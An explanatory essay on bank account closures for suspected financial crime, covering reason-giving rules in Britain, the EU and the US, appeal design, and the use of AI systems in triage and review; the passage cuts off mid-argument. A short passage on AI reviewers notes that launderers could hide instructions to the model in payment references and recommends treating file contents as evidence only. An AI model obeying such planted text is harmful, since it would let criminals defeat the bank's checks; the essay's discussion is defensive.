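Until this year, British law did not generally require a bank to explain why it was closing an account. HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* changed this for open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must give at least 90 days' notice and reasons that are "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why the account is being closed. It must also explain how to complain to the bank and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms for free.

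The shopkeeper opened her account eleven years ago, so the new rule does not apply to her. Under the old rule, if her contract provides for closure on notice, the bank can close her account with two months' notice and without giving reasons. The new rule will apply to long-standing customers only when they make new contracts.

The extra month matters if she wants to complain. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures* gives a bank eight weeks to answer a complaint about a closure. If she complained on the day the notice arrived, 90 days' notice would give her about a month between the bank's deadline and the closure to go to the ombudsman or find another bank, compared with a few days under two months' notice.

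Larger businesses can agree to waive the protection, but HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the regulations (2025) confirms that consumers, charities and micro-enterprises cannot. A small family grocery would normally count as a micro-enterprise.

For a new customer, the exceptions matter more. A bank need not send any notice, or give any reasons, in five situations:

- It cannot complete the customer checks that money-laundering law requires.
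- Immigration law requires it to close the account.
- It has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the payment service in connection with a serious crime.
- The FCA or a government minister requires the closure.
- It reasonably believes that the customer probably committed an offence while providing goods or services to someone else, and used the account in connection with it.

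The last exception closely fits bank A's accusation, since exchanging currency for other people is a service. But "reasonably believes" is a fairly demanding standard. If bank A also thought she might be laundering money, which is on the list of serious crimes, it would need only reasonable grounds to suspect it. The Treasury originally proposed reasonable belief for serious crime too, but lowered the standard after firms said it would be too hard to meet. Suspicion is already the standard in other financial crime laws, so a higher one here could have forced a bank to keep serving someone it was reporting.

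The shopkeeper could argue that bank A had no reasonable grounds, because it had not read the payment references it held, which pointed to an innocent explanation. But to make that argument she would have to know the accusation, which the exception lets the bank withhold.

It is reasonable not to make a bank handle a suspected launderer's money for another 90 days, but that justifies only a shorter notice period. By contrast, if a customer's behaviour towards staff amounts to certain harassment or public order offences, the same regulations let the bank drop the 90 days but still require it to send a notice with reasons, without delay. They also provide that where the duty to give reasons conflicts with another law, the other law prevails "to the extent of the conflict". These two rules would have been enough for suspected crime, because the bank could have closed the account at once and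 given the reasons it lawfully could, leaving out anything that would tip the customer off.

A bank might object that this would require its staff to judge thousands of letters, and that they could go to prison for a bad mistake. Many would probably write something vague to be safe. That's a fair concern, but the present rule also weakens secrecy. DLA Piper's *Payment services and payment accounts* (2025) notes that the exceptions do not cover closures over credit or reputational risk. As more contracts come under the new rules, customers who lose accounts for those reasons will get an explanation, so a customer who gets none will have good reason to suspect that the bank thinks they are a criminal.

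### The American permission to speak

US banks had told regulators they were unsure what they could say to customers during a fraud investigation. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives suspicion reports, and four banking regulators responded on 2 September 2026. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) confirms that a bank may not disclose a report or anything that would reveal its existence. But the ban does not cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents.

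A bank may therefore discuss dates, amounts and the people involved, ask what a payment was for, and tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. It may also discuss these facts with another bank. According to the joint statement, sharing the underlying facts alone doesn't count as revealing that the bank has filed a report, even if an informed customer might guess that it has.

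This is clearer than the position in Britain, where, under the High Court ruling, the offence covers the information in the report. But the American statement does not require banks to tell customers anything. It leaves the law unchanged and tells banks to judge each communication case by case. If bank A were American, it could lawfully tell the shopkeeper a great deal or nothing.

In *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)*, the law firm Sidley still expects the statement to put some pressure on banks. A bank that has refused to explain itself can no longer blame the secrecy of suspicion reports when an examiner or a customer's lawyer asks why. That may help a customer who sues, but it won't do much for one who has only the bank's letter.

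| What the shopkeeper might want | EU, from July 2027 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason for the closure | She can obtain one if the decision came from automation or AI, subject to the exception for reports | The bank must give one for contracts made from 28 April 2026, unless an exception applies | The joint statement creates no duty |
| The payments that worried the bank | Probably allowed, if the bank does not reveal that it assessed them for reporting | Allowed unless this is likely to prejudice an investigation | Allowed |
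| Whether the bank filed a report | Banned | A crime if likely to prejudice an investigation | Banned |
| Time before the closure | Article 76 sets no period | 90 days, or two months for older contracts, unless an exception applies | The joint statement sets no period |

### Three letters bank A could write

The silent letter is short:

> We have decided to close your account on 14 September. We made this decision in line with our terms and conditions, and we are unable to discuss it further.

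Bank A can lawfully send this because her contract is old. For a contract made after April 2026, it would be lawful only if one of the exceptions applied. The shopkeeper can do very little with it. She might guess that the bank dislikes cash businesses and send the bank eleven years of tax returns that have nothing to do with the accusation.

A lawful and useful letter gives her the facts and asks about them:

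> We plan to close your account on 14 September because we do not understand the purpose of some of your transfers. Over six months, three people each paid you £200 a month, and about £800 a month went abroad in another currency. We did not read the payment references or ask you about the payments. Please tell us who sent the money, who received it and why, with any proof of how you know them. Before the closing date, someone who took no part in the decision will read your answer alongside the original payments. We have also placed a warning on a fraud database, and we will ask for its removal if your answer shows we were wrong. You can complain to us, and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

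This leaves out the accusation of currency exchange, which would have made the mistake easier for her to spot. But she can still answer it, because the questions lead directly to her brothers and parents. An American bank could add that it suspected unlicensed currency exchange. A British bank would have to consider whether even the questions might harm a live investigation, and its reporting officer should check the letter before the bank sends it. A bank in the EU would be safer describing the questions as part of its ordinary customer checks.

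An unlawful letter would be more dramatic:

> We are closing your account because we reported you to the National Crime Agency on 3 June for running an unlicensed currency exchange. Its officers have since asked us for your payment records.

This reveals both the report and an investigation. The EU and US rules forbid it outright, and in Britain it would almost certainly be a crime while the investigation was active. It also helps her less than the useful letter does, because she learns about the report, which she can't withdraw, but not which payments led to it or what evidence would clear her. Bank A can keep the report secret and still tell her most of what she needs to defend herself.

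Ideally, bank A would have asked these questions before deciding to close the account. In the bunq case, the bank blocked the customer's account before his deadline for sending documents about his income. He sent them, and the bank unblocked the account the same day.

### Do reasons help criminals adapt?

Bunq argued in the same case that revealing how its monitoring worked would help criminals get round it. The court agreed that this risk outweighed the customer's interest in knowing more, and noted that he already knew a payment had triggered the checks and could see all his own payments. EU lawmakers wrote that access to information about suspicion reports would "seriously undermine" the fight against money laundering. Both arguments are plausible, but neither bunq nor the lawmakers gave figures for how often criminals learn from explanations or how much more they launder as a result.

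The risk depends a lot on what the bank reveals. Suppose a bank closes accounts that send money abroad too soon after receiving it, and a launderer knows that the minimum wait is between 1 and 30 days. If the bank's letter states the limit, the launderer learns it from one closed account. If the bank says nothing, the launderer can still try 15 days with the first account, then go higher or lower depending on whether the bank closes it. Each result halves the possibilities, so five accounts are enough to find the limit.

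Real monitoring is much less predictable than this, so the launderer would need more accounts and a lot of time. The bank's silence usefully slows the search, but the launderer still learns from which accounts are closed. A list of the customer's own payments, with no limits or scores, adds fairly little to what the launderer could already work out.

Warning a launderer before police freeze the money could ruin an investigation, but the same information may be harmless two years later. A bank could therefore send a brief letter at first and a fuller one once the authorities confirmed that it would do no harm. Britain's tipping-off offence allows this because it covers only disclosures likely to prejudice an investigation, but the EU's ban would still prevent the bank from revealing that it had filed a report.

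Banks could also give fuller reasons to a random half of the customers whose accounts they close. They should leave out live investigations, then compare how many customers in each group prove the bank wrong and how often they later turn up in confirmed fraud cases. If fuller reasons helped many innocent customers clear themselves and made no visible difference to fraud, the case for withholding them would be much weaker.

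### Testing reasons that the customer cannot see

Sometimes a bank can't tell a customer the reason for a decision. Someone else then has to check the reason, and there are several ways to arrange this.

The simplest option is to give the customer a summary of the allegation, from which the bank or an outside body has removed the sensitive details. Its value depends on how specific it is. In Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5848513*, a customer of the business account provider Tide lost an account without notice and did not get back some of the money in it. The ombudsman described the secret evidence as relating to "account use and Tide's procedures", which is too vague for anyone to answer. A summary such as "We do not know why three people pay you each month" is almost as short, but a customer could answer it quickly.

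In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. It held that a suspect under such an order must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to an advocate. The ruling doesn't bind banks, but a similar test would work well for account closures. The bank's summary of its suspicions would be good enough if an innocent customer could use it to work out what evidence to send.

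An ombudsman can also read the full reasons in confidence. The FCA reports that Britain's ombudsman has a dedicated team for account closures that can assess financial crime concerns. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5498542*, a First Direct customer complained that he couldn't address the bank's concerns because he didn't know what they were. The ombudsman read the bank's evidence without sharing it with him, found no sign of an improper reason, and called the closure "a legitimate exercise of its commercial discretion".

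The Financial Ombudsman Service reached a similar outcome in *DRN-5739583*. A British customer of Russian descent had asked Cynergy Bank whether he could receive payments from Russia, and the bank later closed his accounts. When he requested his data, he received redacted comments suggesting that bank staff had questioned the decision among themselves. The ombudsman accepted that the comments were unhelpful but held that the bank did not have to be explicit about its reasons.

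An independent reader is much better than none, and these decisions may well be right. The closures also predate the new British rules, which will give some future customers a right to reasons that these two did not have. But the ombudsman mostly asked whether the bank had acted properly, and a bank can act properly and still be wrong about the customer. The ombudsman should therefore ask for the original payments as well as the bank's case file, and put neutral questions to the customer. Asking the shopkeeper about her regular transfers would reveal no secrets and would probably solve the case.

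A security-cleared advocate can go further by arguing against the evidence on the customer's behalf. Britain has used such advocates in immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s. They read the secret material and challenge it at a closed hearing, but once they have read it, they generally need permission to speak to the person they represent. For the shopkeeper, this would work only if the advocate had asked about her family beforehand, or could ask a court to approve a question. Advocates are also too expensive for most account closures, which would need a cheaper option, such as an ombudsman's employee assigned to look for an innocent explanation.

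Under the EU regulation, a customer who cannot see the information about a report can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed their data lawfully, and the authority can tell them the result. From July 2027, banks must keep an unredacted record of each assessment for five years after the relationship with the customer ends, even if they decided not to report, so the authority will have something to examine. A bank can process data lawfully and still be wrong about a customer, so the customer should ask the authority specifically whether the data were accurate and complete.

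Finally, a court can order the bank to hand over the report itself, as happened in Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank in 2018. According to Legal Futures' *Barrister wins right to see reports his bank made to police*, NatWest froze one of barrister David Lonsdale's seven accounts for eight days in March 2017, and all of them that December, while it filed suspicion reports. It later reopened them and gave him notice that it would close them. When he asked for his data, the bank gave him four pages.

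Lonsdale sued for breach of contract, breach of data protection law and defamation, arguing that NatWest had never genuinely suspected him. Kingsley Napley's *Disclosure of Suspicious Activity Reports may not amount to Tipping-off* (2018) explains that NatWest mentioned its reports in its written defence, and a party to a lawsuit can normally inspect documents the other side mentions. NatWest objected that showing him the reports would be tipping off. The judge found no evidence that it would, or that reports about sixteen months old still had to be confidential. She ordered the bank to disclose them within fourteen days, which gave the National Crime Agency time to object. She also held that the bank's view of what counted as his personal data was far too narrow, but left a trial to decide whether the bank could withhold the data under an exemption for preventing crime.

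Lonsdale shows that a suspicion report need not stay secret forever. Its procedure was sensible because the judge looked for actual evidence of harm and the agency that would know about any investigation had a chance to speak. An EU court would find it harder to do the same after July 2027, because the ban there has no prejudice test and no clear exception for a customer's lawsuit. In Britain, Osmond does not overrule Lonsdale, but banks will probably cite Osmond when an investigation is still active.

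Few people could follow Lonsdale's example. He was a barrister, and the shopkeeper would be paying for a High Court case while she had nowhere to deposit her takings. The extract from the judgment in *Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank Plc* also shows that the main question in the contract claim was whether the bank's staff had a genuine suspicion. Bank A's report would probably show that its staff did, since they sincerely believed a bad summary. She would learn from the report what they had accused her of, but she might lose her contract claim because of it.

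## Designing an appeal that can change the outcome

The shopkeeper needs someone to check whether she actually exchanged currency for other people, and to reopen her account if she did not. A court that asks instead whether bank A's staff sincerely suspected her will probably find that they did. Most banks already have a complaints process, but it may exclude people in her position, leave her without money while she waits, apply the wrong test, make her prove too much, give the case to someone who trusts the same summary, take months, or end in only an apology.

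### Who can appeal, and against what

People should be able to appeal anything a firm does that harms them, including a closure, a blocked payment, a fraud marker or a refusal. They don't need to appeal alerts, most of which analysts dismiss without the customer noticing.

An appeal process open only to account holders would be too narrow. The shopkeeper was never a customer of bank B, which refused her. Her brothers may not be customers of bank A, which could block the £200 that each of them sends. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service accepts complaints from would-be customers and very small businesses, so she could complain to it about both banks.

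She should also be able to do this alone and for free. In the second half of 2024, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld about 37% of the complaints consumers brought themselves, and about 25% of those brought by professional representatives, who take a share of any compensation. This suggests that people can win without paying anyone, though it doesn't show that professional help harms a complaint, because the representatives may have brought weaker cases.

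### Money while the appeal runs

Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says that Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 inside and almost ruined the business. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reported in October that Horn was still trying to get the money after 18 months and was suing the bank, partly to win protections for other customers. The bank may have had good grounds, but a business that can't reach its money for 18 months could fail before anyone finds out whether it did.

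Something similar happened to thousands of people at once in Thailand in September 2025. Police and banks were chasing stolen money that scammers had passed through mule accounts. Scam victims took about 20 hours on average to realise what had happened and report it, and by then the scammers had often moved the money on or spent it. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports that the authorities therefore froze every account the money had passed through, including those of many ordinary traders.

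Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts in five days, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Many small retailers complained that they had little or no warning or right of redress, according to Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts*. A satay vendor and a chicken rice shop put up signs refusing bank transfers, and people queued at cash machines across the country. Thailand's central bank later confirmed that fear of freezes had caused unusual cash withdrawals in September 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), so the freezes also affected many people whose accounts still worked.

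Officials replied that banks were holding only the suspected sums, and The Nation reported a seven-day limit. That would be much milder than a freeze, but The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025) reported that a hold larger than the balance appeared as a negative figure. A stallholder with a negative balance can't buy the next day's chicken, just as if the account were frozen.

Suppose bank A restricts the shopkeeper's account when it contains £9,000, including £600 that her brothers have just sent. The bank has at least four options.

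| Measure | What she can use | What happens to the shop | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Nothing | She can't pay suppliers or rent | Strong evidence that most of the money is criminal and about to move |
| Hold on the suspected sum | £8,400 | It trades normally | A particular payment that may belong to a victim |
| Living allowance | A fixed amount each week | She can buy food but perhaps not stock | All the money is suspect, but the customer has to live |
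| Restricted account | Everything, except for transfers abroad | It takes card payments and pays its bills | The bank suspects a pattern of payments |

A hold works well for scams because the money can be returned to a victim. Bank A suspects a pattern, but no victim is waiting for the £600. The restricted account fits best because it stops the transfers that worried the bank and keeps the shop open. Her parents would go without their £800 a month, so she would still need a quick decision.

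Bank A could object that handling money it suspects may itself be a crime. As Which? explains, a British bank with suspicions about an account must report it to the National Crime Agency and freeze the funds until it gets clearance. But British law already allows for basic spending. Banks may process payments below a set threshold without asking the agency first. A court that freezes an account can release money for living expenses or to keep a business running, and the government can license people on its sanctions list to pay for basic needs. A customer whom a language model misread may have nobody to ask for a similar exception, even though people under formal sanctions can apply for one. The National Crime Agency could agree a standard allowance in advance, so that banks would not need permission in each case.

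### Basic accounts at another bank

A basic account elsewhere would also help. EU law gives every consumer legally resident in the EU the right to a basic payment account, which covers deposits, withdrawals, transfers, direct debits and card payments. In 2022 a Slovenian bank, now called OTP banka, refused to open one for a man identified in court papers as LH. The US Treasury had put him on a sanctions list, but no court had convicted him of the offence behind the listing. He was not under UN, EU or Slovenian sanctions.

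In *LH v OTP banka*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in June 2026 that a foreign sanctions listing does not by itself justify a refusal. The court's *Banking services* (2026) explains that a bank may treat the listing as one factor in an individual assessment. The bank can refuse only if that assessment shows that it could not manage the risk effectively with measures proportionate to its nature and size.

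A fraud marker resembles a sanctions listing because it is another organisation's conclusion about a person. By the ruling's reasoning, bank B would have to look at the shopkeeper's own circumstances before refusing her a basic account. But the ruling concerned sanctions lists, and British courts don't have to follow it. The EU right to a basic account is also for consumers, so she might be able to use the account to pay household bills but not to run the shop.

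### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what evidence should make a decision maker change an automated decision by its own standards. Their examples are loans and exam cheating, but the account also fits a bank looking for launderers. The bank wants to close an account only if the customer launders money, which it can't observe directly. It therefore estimates the probability and closes the account when

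$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the recorded facts about the customer, $\hat{p}$ is the bank's model, and $\tau$ is the highest risk the bank will accept. The bank can be wrong about the person, because she is innocent. It can also be wrong about what the facts justify, because the true probability given her true facts, $p(x)$, is not above $\tau$. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision contestable on either basis, but the person's innocence is the stronger ground for reversal.

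They identify three kinds of evidence that can make a decision indefensible. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose bank A builds 20 models by the same method from the same data, and 13 would close the shopkeeper's account while 7 would keep it open. Only one answer can be correct for given facts and a given limit, so at least 7 of the 20 models are wrong about her, and the estimated chance that a model built this way is wrong in her case is at least 35%. If the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used, that is a serious problem for its decision.

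A decision can also be wrong because it relies on incorrect facts. If bank A's file includes someone else's fraud conviction, and the model would have kept the account open without it, the closure is wrong by the bank's own standards. To find such errors, customers need to see the facts on file and ask what the model would have decided with different ones. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people run a limited number of these queries.

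Finally, there may be evidence that the model never considered. Suppose 30% of customers with the shopkeeper's payment pattern launder money. Proof that the senders are close relatives is available to 90% of the innocent customers with this pattern, but to only 5% of the launderers. If she provides that proof, the probability that she is a launderer becomes

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 2.3\%$$

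A bank that closes accounts above 20% should now keep hers open. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the bank weighs it correctly. This is true on average, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. The bank's model also has no input for the brothers' identity documents, so someone has to judge how much they matter.

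Common explanation methods provide much weaker grounds for appeal. Bank A might tell the shopkeeper that it would have kept her account open if two people had paid in instead of three. She could reasonably reply that one extra sender should not change the decision. But even if she is right, she has shown only that the model is wrong about one of the two cases. The mistake could be keeping an account with two senders open, in which case the model was right to close hers.

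### What changes when the facts come from another system

The formal result about disagreeing models assumes that the recorded facts are accurate, and the one about incorrect facts assumes that the model is correct. In a chain, the facts and the model can both be wrong. For example, the bank may have trained its model on years of analysts' mistakes and then given it an inaccurate summary.

Agreement among models can also be misleading. If all 20 models read the triage agent's summary, an error in it could lead them all to close the account. The estimated minimum chance of error would then be zero, even though every model was wrong. The bank would have to rebuild the summary from the original payments before comparing the models.

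The fraud marker is a different problem. Bank B's file correctly records that a marker exists, so the shopkeeper has no error to correct there. The accusation behind the marker is false, but only bank A holds the evidence for it. If bank B lets her query its model, she will learn that it would accept her without the marker, but she still won't be able to disprove the accusation there.

An appeal should therefore let her challenge any finding that the decision relied on, whichever system or firm produced it. Bank B would have to ask bank A for the evidence or stop relying on the marker. The reviewer should also be able to correct several errors together, such as the bad summary and the false conviction.

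Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately take the bank's aims and risk limit as given, so their account doesn't cover complaints that the limit is too strict or that the rule discriminates against families with relatives abroad. They also assume that both sides want the right answer, and leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when that isn't so. Someone other than the bank has to settle these questions, because a bank is not a neutral judge of its own account closures.

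### Who has to prove what

It makes sense for each side to prove what it can. The shopkeeper can prove who her brothers are, but not that she has never exchanged currency for anyone. Bank A can show what it concluded and from which payments, even though it can't know her family. So the bank states its grounds, the customer gives an explanation with whatever documents she has, and the bank must then show why the explanation is not good enough.

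An English shipping case suggests how a court might treat a bank that stops after the first step. *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, an article by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes Tonzip Maritime v 2Rivers, in which a shipowner refused to deal with a Russian company's cargo because screening software had linked the company to a person under sanctions. The court found that the owner had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach of sanctions. There was no evidence that the person controlled the company in practice, and the owner had not properly considered documents on that point. The case was decided under a contract clause about sanctions, so it doesn't set the standard for account closures, but the court treated the software match only as a reason to investigate.

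In Britain, a bank can usually end a customer's contract by giving notice, without proving any wrongdoing, but a fraud marker requires evidence. Lunn (2023) explains in *Banks accused of closing accounts of innocent customers* that a firm filing a marker with Cifas must have reasonable grounds for believing that someone committed or attempted fraud, supported by clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. If a bank closes an account because it thinks the customer is a criminal, it should have to meet something close to that standard on appeal, because the customer suffers much the same harm as from a marker.

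The outcome of an appeal also depends heavily on what the appellant has to disprove. The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025) describes how Thai reviewers checked whether an account's activity looked normal and whether its owner was on a watchlist. On one Sunday they reviewed more than 100 cases and unblocked 11. The Nation reports that most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money. But an innocent satay seller also has a direct link if a scammer buys lunch with that money, so the low figure is weak evidence that nine in ten appellants were criminals. Reviewers should have asked whether the seller knew where the money came from and whether the payment matched an ordinary sale.

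### Do reviewers correct wrong advice?

A reviewer is useful only if they sometimes disagree with the first decision. Experiments in medicine show how hard this can be when a machine made that decision. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

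Language models can mislead trained people too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with diagnostic advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. Training and experience may help, but neither is enough to rely on.

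Comparable experiments with bank investigators are hard to find. An appeal might produce better results than these studies, because the customer's objection tells the reviewer where to look. It might also produce worse ones, because a reviewer at bank A may worry about embarrassing colleagues and about how a regulator will react. There are some signs of excessive trust in compliance software. Mason Hayes & Curran cite a July 2025 opinion in which the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, found that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved improper use of such tools.

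### Blind review and fresh evidence

One remedy is to hide the first conclusion from the reviewer. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier, and said the prints came from a famous mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their minds. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the study shows that knowing someone else's conclusion can change how an expert reads evidence.

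A blind reviewer of the shopkeeper's case would first read the original payments and her explanation, and write down a provisional view. The reviewer should then see the triage agent's summary, the analyst's notes and the first decision, because they may contain something important, such as a link between one of the senders and a known fraud. If the reviewer then changes the provisional view, they should record in the file which new fact caused the change.

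Blind review would still fail if the reviewer saw only the data that the agent had retrieved, because an independent person could reach the same wrong conclusion from it. The reviewer also needs the payment references and the chance to question the shopkeeper. Fresh evidence probably matters more for the shopkeeper than blind review does, because even a reviewer who knew the first decision would have trouble dismissing three identity documents with her surname.

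A bank could test how the material shown to reviewers affects their decisions, using 100 old cases in which it now knows the customer was innocent and 100 confirmed frauds. Some reviewers would see the summary first, others would see the original payments first, and a third group would also get the customer's answers. The bank should count how many innocent customers' accounts and how many fraudsters' accounts each group would restore. It needs both figures because a reviewer who restored every account would be right about all the innocent customers but wrong about all the fraudsters.

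### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer could read every payment in the shopkeeper's file within seconds, at any hour, without the reluctance a person might feel about overruling a colleague. The main problem is that it may repeat the first system's mistake. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the reviewer from a different vendor is therefore sensible, but it may prevent fewer repeated mistakes than a bank expects.

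A better task for the AI reviewer would be to list the records that the triage agent never opened, retrieve them, and look for the most plausible innocent explanation. In the shopkeeper's case, this would find the payment references immediately. The bank could also let the AI restore access when the evidence is strong, but require a person to approve every refusal so that someone could notice a mistaken one.

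Launderers would try to exploit this, for example by forging documents or hiding instructions to the model in a payment reference. The system should treat everything in the file as evidence, never as instructions, and confirm important documents with whoever issued them. It should also restore only limited access to the account at first. If a bank includes an AI reviewer in the test with 200 old cases, it can find out whether the AI catches different mistakes than the human reviewers do, which matters more than the AI's overall score.

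### Whether an appeal feels fair

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people are more willing to accept decisions against them when they get reasons they can understand and a chance to give their side. Abiri argues that people need accessible ways to challenge an AI system's decision, impartial review and effective redress, and that remedies should correct the rule as well as the individual outcome.

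Adding an appeal does not reliably make people feel that a decision was fair. In a 2020 online experiment, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions. None improved people's ratings of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control compared with having no appeal. Many participants used the appeal to object to the whole system, including its use of automation.

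The design of the review seems to matter more. In 2022 Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, the chance to take part, and a quick answer. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest. Some judged fairness partly by how likely a process was to give them the result they wanted, which makes the ratings hard to interpret.

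Neither study involved people who had lost a bank account. Perceived fairness is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because a friendly phone call could make a customer feel better about a decision that was still wrong. A bank should measure both, using blind re-examination to check how often appeals correct mistakes.

### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

Different parts of an appeal need different deadlines. The shopkeeper needs to pay suppliers this week, but the bank may need longer to check documents from abroad. A reasonable rule might require the bank to decide on interim access within one working day and on the closure within two weeks. The bank should not close the account before it has answered the appeal.

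Thailand shows that a bank can decide quickly. Under pressure, the authorities cut the time for releasing an innocent person's account from between three and seven days to four hours, or one working day at most. MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) summarises the central bank's rule similarly, with the time limit starting once the bank has verified that the customer is innocent. A bank can therefore meet the deadline while taking weeks over the verification, so the time limit should start when the customer complains.

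Paperwork can also delay the start of an appeal. More than 1,300 people asked the Thai government's centre to unblock an account, but only about 300 supplied the name, identity number, account number and bank name that it needed. A customer's own bank has all of these, so an appeal should begin when the customer says that something is wrong, and the bank should fill in the details.

A missed deadline needs a consequence. Thai officials said that a suspension would end if police found no new evidence within seven days, so the investigators have to act to keep it in place. Under a similar rule, bank A's restrictions would end if the bank missed its deadline, unless a court or the crime agency agreed to extend them. The firm must also carry out the decision on time. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reports that under Thailand's 2026 rules on refunds for scam victims, financial firms have seven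 days to comply with an official order to lift a freeze.

The British route takes much longer. A bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint before the shopkeeper can insist on taking it to the ombudsman. Between April and June 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation. So even a case in the faster half could take nearly five months, plus any wait for an investigator, and bank A can close her account after two months. Courts are even slower. Willkie (2026) reports that LH asked for his account in March 2022. The EU ruling came more than four years later, and the Slovenian court still had to decide his case after that.

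### What the reviewer can order

The reviewer needs power over the things that harmed the customer, because a complaints handler who can offer only £200 and an apology will tend to resolve every case that way. For the shopkeeper, this means reopening the account, ordering the removal of the marker, and making bank B decide again without it. The reviewer should also be able to demand the original payments and the handover records, allow interim access to money, award compensation, and report the fault to whoever can repair the triage agent.

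A bank must comply with a final decision from Britain's ombudsman if the customer accepts it, and the decision can require the bank to take specific steps. The ombudsman upholds about three in ten complaints, meaning that the outcome changes in the customer's favour.

| Complaints to the ombudsman | Period | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All products | April–June 2026 | 26%, or 30% without complaints about commission on car loans |
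| Current accounts, all complaints | January–March 2026 | 28% |
| Business current accounts, all complaints | January–March 2026 | 24% |
| Closures of current accounts | 2022/23 | 25% |
| All account closures | 2023/24 | 36% |

The figures for January to March come from the Financial Ombudsman Service's product data, and the 2022/23 figure comes from Lunn. City AM's *Business 'debanking' complaints nearly double in a year* reports the 36% rate from the ombudsman's letter to a parliamentary committee. In earlier years the rate was 27% or less. More recent rates for closures alone do not appear to be public.

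The success rate for complaints like the shopkeeper's could be quite different from 36%. Kubiak (2024), in *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*, divides that year's 3,858 closure complaints into 3,153 general ones and 705 that involved financial crime concerns or people with political connections. The shopkeeper's complaint would be among the 705, which are probably harder to win because the ombudsman often reads secret evidence that the customer can't answer.

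Lunn reports that customers who win typically receive compensation and an apology, but rarely get the account back. The ombudsman's overturn rate therefore doesn't measure how often banks restore accounts. An account at another bank might be good enough for some customers, if no marker stops them from getting one.

The usual compensation for lost access to money can be small. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman considered the case of a customer who could not reach about £60,000 for six months after NatWest closed an account. The ombudsman normally awarded simple interest at 8% a year, which comes to about £2,400. The shopkeeper would get £360 by the same method if she lost access to £9,000 for as long. That rate is fair for lending someone money, but it doesn't reflect the harm to a shop that can't buy stock.

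A person can also win against one decision without changing the original one. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5313250*, the Co-operative Bank blocked a customer's accounts in October 2023 and was not satisfied with her explanation of some transactions. An order in December froze the accounts for 12 months. The order ended early, in March 2024, and the bank then closed her account. When a freezing order ends, the bank should at least have to reconsider its own decision and say what evidence still supports it, even though the end of the order doesn't prove that the customer is innocent.

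### Slow, costly and open to criminals

Banks can reasonably worry about the cost of appeals. They pay the ombudsman £650 for each case after the first three in a year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). The fee applies even when the bank wins, so giving in to a weak complaint may be cheaper than fighting it. The six largest British banks paid £38.8 million in ombudsman fees in the year to March 2025, as City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports.

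Closures account for little of that. At £650 each, the 3,858 closure complaints in 2023/24 would have cost about £2.5 million. British banks ended at least 317,000 customer relationships over financial crime that year, according to figures in GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, so the fees would have come to no more than about £8 per closure. If ten times as many people complained, the cost would be about £80 per closure. Banks would also have to pay for their own staff time, but the total would still be modest for checking a decision that can destroy a business.

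The objection about criminals is more serious, since launderers can appeal too. The invented bank closes the accounts of 999 innocent people and 729 launderers. Suppose half of the innocent people appeal, and a quarter of the launderers, who have more reason to avoid attention. A reviewer with new evidence restores the accounts of 80% of the innocent people who appeal and 5% of the launderers who do.

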